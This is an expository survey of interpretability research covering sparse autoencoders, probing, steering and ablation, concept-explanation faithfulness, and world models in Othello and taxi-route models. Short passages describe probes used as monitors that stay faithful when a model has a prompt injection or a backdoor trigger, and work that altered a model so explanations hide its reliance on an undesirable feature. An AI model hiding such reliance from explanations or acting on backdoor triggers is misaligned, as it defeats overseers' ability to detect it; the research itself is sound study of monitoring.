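Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (revised January 2026). Transformers are the standard design for language models. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of trained language models of many sizes, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then compared two common kinds of quality score, one for how well the SAE rebuilds the activations and one for how well an automatic description of a feature predicts which passages activate it. In many settings, the scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained ones.

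Text has plenty of structure before any model processes it, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An SAE trained on such a network can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, such as *bank*. The description "the word *bank*" predicts the feature's activity very well, so the feature gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing about banks.

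The finding undermines the common argument that an SAE must have uncovered what a model learned because its features are easy to describe. If trained and random models pass this test about equally often, passing it barely changes the probability that the SAE has done so. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues were of neurons rather than SAE features, and the paper had other tests to support them, but the same comparison with a random network would show how much of their 95% accuracy depends on training.

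Features from trained and random models can have equal average scores but differ greatly in content, so similar scores do not show that the trained models' features are meaningless or that both kinds of model contain the same features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and measuring how abstract their features are. For example, a feature for financial trouble in any wording is more abstract than one for the word "bank". A feature that responds to both pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and its name in several languages is much better evidence of learning than a high average score, because there is no reason for random weights to produce similar activations for these inputs.

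## Whether the model uses the concepts it encodes

A model can learn a concept and represent it clearly enough for a probe to detect, yet not use it. Only some directions in the activation space affect later layers, and a probe can't show which ones.

### Information that a model has no use for

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) set up a case in which they knew a property was useless to the model. Their models classified whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Probes can recover the tense of the main verb from models trained on this task, and researchers often took such results as a sign that the models rely on the property.

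Ravichander and colleagues trained one set of models on 69,652 pairs selected so that both main verbs are in the past tense, and another set on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Tense can't help a model sort the past-tense pairs, because it never varies. For one common model design, a probe identified tense with 82.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, where guessing gives 50%. A similar comparison for whether the subject was singular or plural gave 79.5% and 78.8%. The key words in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probe can't simply have memorised them.

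Most of the information came from the word vectors the models started with, which other researchers had trained on large collections of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a model with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still better than guessing. In artificial tasks, the models even encoded properties that varied at random and were unrelated to the right answer. Training rewards a network for right answers, so unneeded information can remain as long as it doesn't make the answers worse.

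These experiments show that a probe can accurately detect a property that the model doesn't rely on. They used small networks of an older design, so they don't show how common this is in current language models. To find out what a model relies on, one has to change its activations and see what happens to its output.

### Removing a direction

Harding's test for use requires a change that destroys the information about one property and leaves the rest intact. The usual attempt is a projection, which flattens the activation vector along the concept direction. If *a* is the activation vector and *v* the concept direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

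*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*) *v*.

The dot product *a* · *v* measures how far *a* extends along *v*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

If the direction for "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8) and a picture has the activations (2, 1), their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection therefore subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this new vector with the stripes direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a probe that reads this direction no longer detects stripes.

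The projection's effect on the output depends on the later layers. If they compute the zebra score as 3*a*₁ + 4*a*₂, the score drops from 10 to 0. If they compute it as 4*a*₁ − 3*a*₂, the score stays at 5. The two networks have the same activations at this layer, so the same probe would be equally accurate on both, but only the first network uses stripes.

A single projection seldom removes a concept completely, because other directions may also carry information about it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the projection in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), an early systematic comparison of what a language model encodes with what it uses. For each of several properties, including parts of speech and grammatical relations, they trained a probe on BERT's activations, projected out the direction it found, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until a linear probe could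 do no better than guessing. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words.

Removing many directions will damage a model whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on it. Ranking properties by probe accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show which ones the model depends on most.

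Projecting a concept out of a model's representations removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. Later layers are nonlinear and might still recover some of what remains, so a model whose behavior doesn't change may be relying on information the projection missed.

### Adding a direction and swapping values

The opposite intervention, called steering, adds the direction:

*a*′ = *a* + ε*v*,

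where the number ε sets the strength. With ε = 5, the activations (2, 1) become (5, 5). The zebra score rises from 10 to 35 in the network that uses stripes and stays at 5 in the other.

For language models, researchers usually find *v* from two sets of prompts, with and without the concept. The simplest method is to subtract the average activation vector of the second set from that of the first. If the averages are (4, 3) with the concept and (1, −1) without it, the difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares this method with four other ways to learn a direction, including taking the weights of a linear probe. Some of these methods don't determine which end of the direction stands for the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*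 (2026) chooses the sign that tends to give prompts with the concept higher values.

Adding and removing a direction give different evidence. If removing the "stripes" direction lowers a picture's zebra score, the network depended on stripes for that picture. If adding the direction raises the score, the later layers can respond to stripes, but perhaps only at strengths that no real picture produces.

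Swapping avoids having to choose a strength. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" and "the men with the children" with "are". An analyst runs both sentences, measures how far each activation vector extends along the direction for grammatical number, and gives the first sentence the value from the second:

*a*′ = *a*₁ − (*a*₁ · *v*) *v* + (*a*₂ · *v*) *v*.

If the model now continues the first sentence with "are" and nothing else about its answer changes, it uses this direction to choose the verb. The swap must change only one direction or a small part of the network. Replacing all the activations in a layer would always produce the second sentence's answer, because the later layers would receive the same input as they do for that sentence.

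### Steering hundreds of concepts

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration of steering so far. It covers 512 concepts in five classes, including moods and personalities. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Science* published it in February 2026. An early version, *Aggregate and conquer*, describes how the researchers learned the directions with the Recursive Feature Machine algorithm.

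1. Label a set of prompts by whether they contain the concept (64 can be enough), run them through the model and keep the activation vector of the last token at every layer.
2. For each layer, fit a predictor that estimates the label of a new vector from its distance to the labelled ones.
3. At each labelled vector, compute the gradient of the predictor's estimate.
4. Combine the gradients into a table *M*, the average of each gradient multiplied by itself (an outer product). Use *M* to redefine distance, so that differences in influential directions count for more, and return to step 2.
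5. After a few rounds, take the direction in which *M* is largest, its top eigenvector, as the concept direction for that layer.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose two labelled vectors have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The outer product of each gradient with itself has rows (9, 3), (3, 1) for the first and (9, −3), (−3, 1) for the second. Their average has rows (9, 0), (0, 1). The predictor is therefore much more sensitive to the first activation than to the second, and the top eigenvector is (1, 0). Because the predictor can be nonlinear, the method can also find several directions for a concept that a single direction can't capture.

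The researchers steer a model by adding each layer's direction to the activations of every token at that layer, at a strength they have to find for each concept and model. In the early version, they made models write in other human or programming languages, choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, imitate Shakespeare and vary the rating in a product review. They could also add two directions at once, such as a style and another concept. An older method based on pairs of contrasting prompts failed to steer some of these concepts. In the later work, Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that steering sometimes improved a model's abilities more than prompting.

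The same directions can also be used for monitoring. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up statements, detectors built on the activations of the small language model Llama-3.1-8B were right 93.8% of the time. When researchers asked the models to judge the texts directly, Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.0% of the time and the larger GPT-4o 65.2%. A plain linear method applied to all layers scored 92.9%, so the new algorithm accounts for very little of the advantage.

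The comparison with GPT-4o is somewhat unfair because the detectors trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from the benchmark, while GPT-4o only received a prompt. On another benchmark, the best detector led by 68.4% to 66.9%, which is within the margin of error. The gap between Llama's activations and its own answers is more interesting because it suggests that the model encodes far more about whether a statement is made up than it uses when asked. Part of this gap may arise because a detector can also learn quirks of the benchmark, such as the style of its made-up answers. When Beaglehole and colleagues transferred directions from question answering to a more general part of HaluEval, the gap shrank to 84.6% against 76.8%.

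Radhakrishnan told MIT News that models contain these concepts "but they're not all actively exposed". The steering results support this because a few dozen examples and a simple addition can bring a concept out, which would be surprising if the model had learned nothing about it. The results don't show how often the model uses the same directions when nobody is steering it. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting the method to particular inputs as a next step.

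### Where interventions mislead

The projection in the stripes example left the activations (0.8, −0.6). Many networks replace negative values with zero at every layer, so their later layers would never receive −0.6 from a real picture. Because those layers were not trained on such values, there is no reason to expect them to respond sensibly. If the zebra score falls sharply, the cause could be the loss of stripes or the unfamiliar input. Steering has the same problem when ε is large.

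Choosing what to put in a concept's place is difficult too. Setting its value to zero may not be neutral, because zero may carry information the network uses, and the change can also disturb other concepts. In *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) found that scores based on deleting concepts depend on how one deletes them, and that deletion pushes activations outside their usual range. They also cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer revealed its reliance on an undesirable feature. The altered model still used the feature on real inputs, so a developer could use this method to hide such reliance.

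An intervention can also miss a concept the model uses. A driving system might have two separate detectors for cyclists and brake if either is active. Removing either detector's direction alone changes nothing, because the other detector still triggers the brakes. An engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that the system uses neither, although removing both would stop it from braking for cyclists. So an intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, especially in a large network with many parallel paths.

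A successful intervention shows that a concept influences the output, but not that the model grasps how things are related. In the layer described earlier, four neurons respond to a moving cyclist, a stopped cyclist, a moving car and a stopped car, and the system brakes whenever the first neuron is active. When the cyclist waits at the kerb and the car drives on, the activations are (0, 1, 1, 0) and the system correctly doesn't brake. Adding the direction for "cyclist", (1, 1, 0, 0), gives (1, 2, 1, 0) and makes it brake. Adding the direction for "moving", (1, 0, 1, 0), also makes it brake. Neither result shows that the system brakes for a *moving cyclist* in particular. Showing that would require swapping which of the two is moving and leaving everything else unchanged.

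### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Another approach tests, without changing the activations, whether the concepts in an explanation account for the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja developed such a test in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) for methods that find concepts without labels, such as ACE and CRAFT. For each class, these methods give a few concept directions and a number for the importance of each. Kumar and Ahuja multiply each concept's value in a picture by its importance, add the products and compare the sum with the model's class score.

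The formula is deliberately simple because readers of an explanation do something like this sum in their heads. If getting from the concepts to the answer takes a complicated formula, the explanation doesn't show them how the model reached that answer.

The comparison covers every class. Suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the sum of concepts gives them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Both give the first class the highest probability, so a test of only the top answer would count this as a success. Kumar and Ahuja add up the differences, 0.50 + 0.22 + 0.28, and halve the total to get an error of 0.50, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

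The researchers first checked whether the tests could tell good explanations from bad ones. They built a perfect explanation of a network's last layer by using the layer's own weights as the concept directions and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. A sound test should give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random, and only the new test did. An older test, from the method ICE, still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it doesn't use them. Another, from Yeh and colleagues, trains an extra network to reconstruct the activations from the concepts. In one version, the resulting answers matched the model's for 9% of pictures when the explanation was perfect and for nearly 98% when it was completely random.

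Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, mostly with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts pictures into about a hundred categories. CRAFT's concepts gave the same top class as the model for 90.6% of pictures, but the error in the probabilities was 0.878. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) did best, matching the top class for 99.2% of pictures with an error of 0.195. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE's estimates were off by an average of 3.67 years, while the only other method they could test there was off by an average of 32.6 years.

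One reason for the poor results is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class. For example, dog pictures might have average activations of (4, 3) and flower pictures (4, 0), and the network might use the second activation as its score for "dog". A method that looks only at dogs may choose the direction of their average, (0.8, 0.6), as the dog concept. Its value is 5 for the average dog and 3.2 for the average flower, even though the network's own "dog" score for the average flower is 0. The direction describes dog pictures well, but it depends mostly on the first activation, which is the same for dogs and flowers and which the network doesn't use to tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues had pointed out this kind of mismatch in the earlier version of the work.

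Explaining why a picture was classified as a dog by citing five concepts suggests that a picture without a dog would score low on them, and the test checks whether that is true. One could object that CRAFT was not meant to explain the "dog" score of a flower picture, and the error on flowers may not matter to someone who only wants to know why the network recognised a particular dog. The test's more serious limitation is that it works only on the last layer, where class scores are weighted sums. Most of a network's computation happens in earlier layers, where we can't expect a simple sum to fit.

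The earlier version also tested a source of error that matters for scenes. Most methods record which concepts a picture contains but ignore where the network expects them. When Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja added this spatial information to existing methods, the explanations became more faithful in every case, as one would expect if the network uses information that a list of concepts leaves out.

### Models whose concepts add up exactly

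Researchers can also build a model in which the features' contributions must add up exactly to the output. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts an SAE into an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the activations that the SAE reconstructs from its features. It also uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. For any one picture, what these layers do amounts to multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Each class score is therefore the sum of the contributions from the SAE's features, and researchers can trace each feature back to the pixels in the same way. In one example, a feature for the colour yellow in an early layer supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

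Adding an SAE lowered the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points. Because all classes share one set of features, the explanations can also help people understand the model's mistakes. When the model mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, features that the researchers interpreted as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports.

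Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't show what the output would be without a given concept, because the effective weights in B-cos layers depend on the input. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the usual weighted sum by how closely the input aligns with those weights. For the input (3, 4), the alignment is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the second value contributes 3.2. Setting that value to zero reduces the weighted sum to 1.8 and the alignment to 0.6, so the output falls to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than 3.2.

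Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their contribution measure by deleting features, starting with those that contributed most. Class scores fell faster than when features were ranked by older measures of importance. At early layers, much of the drop came from a few features that were active in every picture and probably represent a general average. The new measure still did better when the researchers kept these features. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable, but FaCT's main claim doesn't depend on them, since the contributions add up by construction.

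Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that such faithfulness does not guarantee that people can interpret the concepts. The arithmetic would be just as exact if every feature responded to an incomprehensible mixture of things. In one study, 38 volunteers found the features much easier to interpret than the network's ordinary units, but they gave some features low ratings. The researchers don't know whether a model without any hard-to-interpret features could be equally accurate.

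The structure of a concept bottleneck model does not guarantee that its slots represent the concepts they are labelled with. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that with enough slots, a linear classifier can recover the original answer even from random mixtures of the activations, because it only has to undo the mixing, much as a probe can recover an input from a layer with random weights. A slot labelled "red wing" may then affect the answer without representing red wings. To address this, Shi and colleagues drop the final classifier and compare the concepts in the picture directly with those in a written description of each class.

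### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In safety work, the most important concept is often one that nobody has thought to test. Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They took training pictures, including medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added shortcuts such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to certain classes. They confirmed that the trained models relied on the shortcuts, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were heatmaps, TCAV-style concept scores and the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

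None of these methods worked when the user didn't know what the shortcut was, and the blurred background was especially hard to detect. Heatmaps also falsely suggested that some models relied on a shortcut.

TCAV succeeded on the captioned pictures, but the researchers had written the captions themselves and knew to test for them. Methods like ACE don't need a list of concepts, but a person still has to look at the image patches and notice what they have in common. That person can easily spot basketball jerseys, but may well label patches of blurred grass "grass" and miss the blur.

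Rebuilding the output could help here, because it can show that the explanation omits something, though not what. Suppose blur decides most of a model's answers and the explanation lists only fur, ears and snout. If blur always accompanies the same breed in the training data, the listed concepts may predict the model's answers very well on similar pictures. But on sharp pictures of that breed, they would predict the usual answer and the model would give a different one. The analyst could then see that the explanation is incomplete, but only if the test set includes such pictures.

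## Tests in small worlds where the true situation is known

In a board game, a short program can work out the contents of every square after every move, whereas nobody can list everything in a photograph that might matter. Researchers can compare this true position with what a probe reads from a model's activations, and can construct a position that differs in a single square. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, make a similar argument for a model trained on navigation in an artificial grid. Because they know exactly how the training text was generated, they can draw stronger conclusions from probes than they could with ordinary text.

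Street maps and simple physics also have the advantage that researchers know the true situation. They suit tests of what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, because the facts change at every step.

### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the whole line, so one move can change squares far from the new disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves (*Emergent World Representations*). Each move was one of 60 "words", one for each square where players can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

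One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a further model without the games that began with it, and this model's error rate was 0.02%.

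They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe that was a small neural network was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

To test whether the model uses the board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They repeated the change at later layers, which would otherwise partly restore the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the change, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions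 scored against the same altered boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the legal moves for impossible boards from its training games, so it must compute them from the contents of the squares.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes did badly because the researchers had trained them to identify each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes on the same model to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

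To see why, let *m* be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. If the activations encode *m* along some direction, black and white discs each lie at +1 on half the turns and at −1 on the other half. Colour depends on a product, which a neural network probe can compute but a linear probe can't. The 75.0% fits this explanation. On average about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time.

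A person looking at the board would naturally describe the discs as black or white. But the model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on whose discs it encloses. An analyst who tried only linear probes for colour would have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

The new directions also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", with an average of 0.02 errors.

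However, the board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model's predicted moves were sometimes all correct at an earlier layer than the first where a probe could read the whole board. This became more common towards the end, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board representation in end games still changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the simpler rule works alongside it.

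Later studies both support and limit the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Othello-GPT predicts the same moves after different openings that lead to the same board. The version trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed on most pairs of openings. It also failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The two versions had performed similarly on the usual tests.

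### Reading who has which job

Researchers can train a probe for each of Othello's 64 fixed squares, but training one for every combination of person and job that a text might mention isn't practical. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) therefore build statements from parts. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they want to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). A list of the four concepts would leave out the binding, meaning who has which job, as in the traffic scenes with the cyclist and the car.

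One study used Tulu-2-13b, a language model with 40 layers, and short texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. The method has three steps.

1. Run a separate linear probe for names, countries, jobs and foods on the activations of every word. Each probe either picks a value, such as "nurse", or reports that none is present.
2. For each country, job or food, measure how strongly its activations are bound to those of each name.
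3. Combine it with the name that has the highest score.

The second step relies on an earlier finding that a word's activations contain one part for its meaning and another, the binding part, for what it belongs with. If Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru, the binding parts of "Alice" and "Laos" match. Swapping the binding parts of "Alice" and "Bob" makes the model treat Alice as living in Peru.

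Feng and colleagues looked for the binding parts by first moving those of both people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, made the right answer more likely. The most effective directions form a "binding subspace", and the similarity of two words within it is their binding score. For example, suppose this subspace has two dimensions, with "Alice" at (1, 0), "Bob" at (0, 1) and "Laos" at (0.9, 0.1). If the score is a plain dot product, "Laos" gets 0.9 with "Alice" and 0.1 with "Bob", so the method outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

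The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They were scored by dividing the number of true statements they output by the number of statements that were true, output by the probes, or both. If a text supports six statements and the probes output six, five of them correct, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the facts.

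The more important tests used three situations in which the model's own answers were wrong. In the first, the input included a prompt injection, which is text designed to mislead the model. In the second, the model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it answer falsely. In the third, its answers showed gender bias. In all three, the probes' statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were. This case of encoding without use is useful because a monitor could compare the probes' statements with the model's answers and flag disagreements.

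However, the method covers a small closed world in which each kind of word goes with exactly one relation, so the probes treat any country as a place where somebody lives. The three steps would not distinguish "Greg lives in Laos" from "Greg has never been to Laos". The texts also describe fixed facts, and Feng and colleagues leave facts that change to future work.

### Binding in larger models and in pictures

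Language models can link things by the order in which the text mentions them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of three boxes that hold an apple, a banana and cherries. When asked about box B, the model uses the box's position in the order to find the second fruit, which works as long as the fruits stay in their original boxes.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts in which the contents of boxes change. In Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than the model Feng and colleagues used, probes did not find the contents of all the boxes in the activations of the last word. The model may keep the information with earlier words and collect what it needs only when it reaches a question. It might also hold the full state in a form that these probes can't read, as happened with the colours in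 Othello.

Models that work with pictures also make binding errors. For example, an image generator may give both the dog and the cat sunglasses and a sun-hat (*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, 2025). Several studies concluded that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions, treats a scene as a bag of words and doesn't reliably record which attribute belongs to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) points out that this evidence comes mainly from linear probes. Whether two patches of an image show the same object depends on both patches, so one alternative is a quadratic probe, which can multiply the activations of one patch by those of the other. But this assumes that each patch contains a single, clearly separated object, which is often untrue in crowded scenes.

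*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) looks for the cause of binding errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, using a task in which it has to find a target among other objects. The study attributes the errors to interference between objects whose representations overlap. Suppose that the model has one activation each for red, green, circle and square, and is looking for a red circle. The red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0), a red square is (1, 0, 0, 1) and a green circle is (0, 1, 1, 0). The dot product of the target with itself is 2, and with each of the other objects it is 1. Models usually divide their attention in proportion to *e* raised to such a score. With ten other objects in the picture, the red circle gets

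*e*² ÷ (*e*² + 10*e*) ≈ 7.4 ÷ 34.6 ≈ 21%

of the attention. If each combination had its own direction, the other objects would score 0 and the red circle would get about 42%. A separate direction for every combination avoids the interference but needs far more room. So a model can represent every colour and every shape correctly and still make more binding errors as the scene becomes more crowded.

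### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Besides Othello, Vafa and colleagues studied language models trained on taxi routes. Each route consists of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the models were trained only on the routes. One model learned from shortest routes, another from approximately shortest routes, and a third from random walks.

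All three models did extremely well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But predicting a single legal turn is easy. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

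A better test uses longer continuations. A theorem about simple rule-based systems implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long. Researchers derived two metrics from this idea.

- **Compression** takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so any continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other is an error. The pair scores 1 if there are no such continuations.
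- **Distinction** takes two routes that end in different states and lists the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the model's own differences that are real. If there are four real differences and the model respects three of them, recall is 0.75. If it treats five continuations as different and three really are, precision is 0.6.

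In both cases, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Approximately shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model could tell different states apart but often failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the model's routes, it included streets labelled northwest that ran east and others that could exist only as flyovers. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the number of mistakes alone doesn't explain the impossible streets.

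The researchers tested the practical consequences by forcing detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model was much less affected. When 75% of turns were random, 74% of its routes were still valid, and 51% were valid when the replacement was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

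Widely used language models also did badly on these metrics. GPT-4 solved all of a set of small seating puzzles when the clues fixed where everyone sat, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

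### Orbits without gravity

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and others, 2025), tests whether a model that predicts the orbits of planets has learned Newton's law of gravitation. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

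The study uses what it calls an inductive bias probe. The researchers train the model further on a few examples of a new task and look at how it generalizes to new cases, rather than reading its activations as the probes described so far do. Here the task was to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that already relies on Newton's law should need only a few examples to get other forces right.

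The orbit model predicted planets' paths very accurately, but the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law. The best-fitting formula the researchers found for those forces makes no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the failure occurs even with training sets of 20 billion tokens, and that its cause was unclear.

One can predict an orbit without knowing anything about forces. If a planet moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees, its next position is always its current position minus the previous one. For example, the positions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) give (−0.5, 0.87). This rule contains no masses or forces, and it would work equally well for a ball on a string. Real orbits are ellipses and need a more complicated rule, but that rule can also describe the path without the force.

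The original training never required the model to learn about forces, and not learning about them is a minor limitation if the model only has to predict more orbits of the same kind. It matters more to someone who hopes that accurate predictions will carry over to a related task. The result also depends on the additional training, which changes the model. A failure shows that the model doesn't readily extend what it has learned in a way that matches Newton's laws, but it is weaker evidence that the model's activations contain no information about forces.

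### How an accurate map can produce impossible routes

A probe could read the current intersection from the random-walk taxi model 99% of the time, yet the model's routes implied a map that couldn't exist. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the model's internals and concluded that it does contain a highly accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position on it.

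They found a direction for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses these directions, they chose two intersections next to the same destination that required different final turns. They let the taxi arrive at one, subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. With random intersections, this happened in 8% of cases. Probes could also predict which intersection a given turn leads to, with 89.2% accuracy, so the model encodes the streets as well as the intersections.

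Beckmann and colleagues found that, besides a map, the model's activations contain a separate "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The bad routes came mainly from long trips. In training, rides started 9 moves from their destination, but in the test used to reconstruct the map, the typical distance was 32. After many moves with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a wrong intersection can become active when the signal is weak. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. The search task revealed the same kind of interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

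Most such slips did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. A turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is therefore usually legal at the right one too, and the model can recover its position from the activations for earlier moves. Even so, 8.5% of rides in the test contained an illegal turn. Accuracy at each step can still be very high, since a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves will make at least one in about 9% of 99-move rides. Unlike random errors, these errors cluster in particular conditions and involve particular wrong intersections, which may be why they distort the map so badly.

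The new analysis also changes what a low compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection and could read the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The model went wrong later, during the long continuation. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the two routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

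If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Success with detours, by a stricter measure that requires the taxi to reach its destination, rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support the explanation, but many of the failures on the compression and detour tests remain.

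For the two models trained on shortest routes, the original conclusion that they lack a coherent map still looks right. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these models with at least 90% accuracy. The original probe's figures of 91% and 92% are much higher because they count positions along routes, so busy intersections are counted many times, and because the probe was of a different kind.

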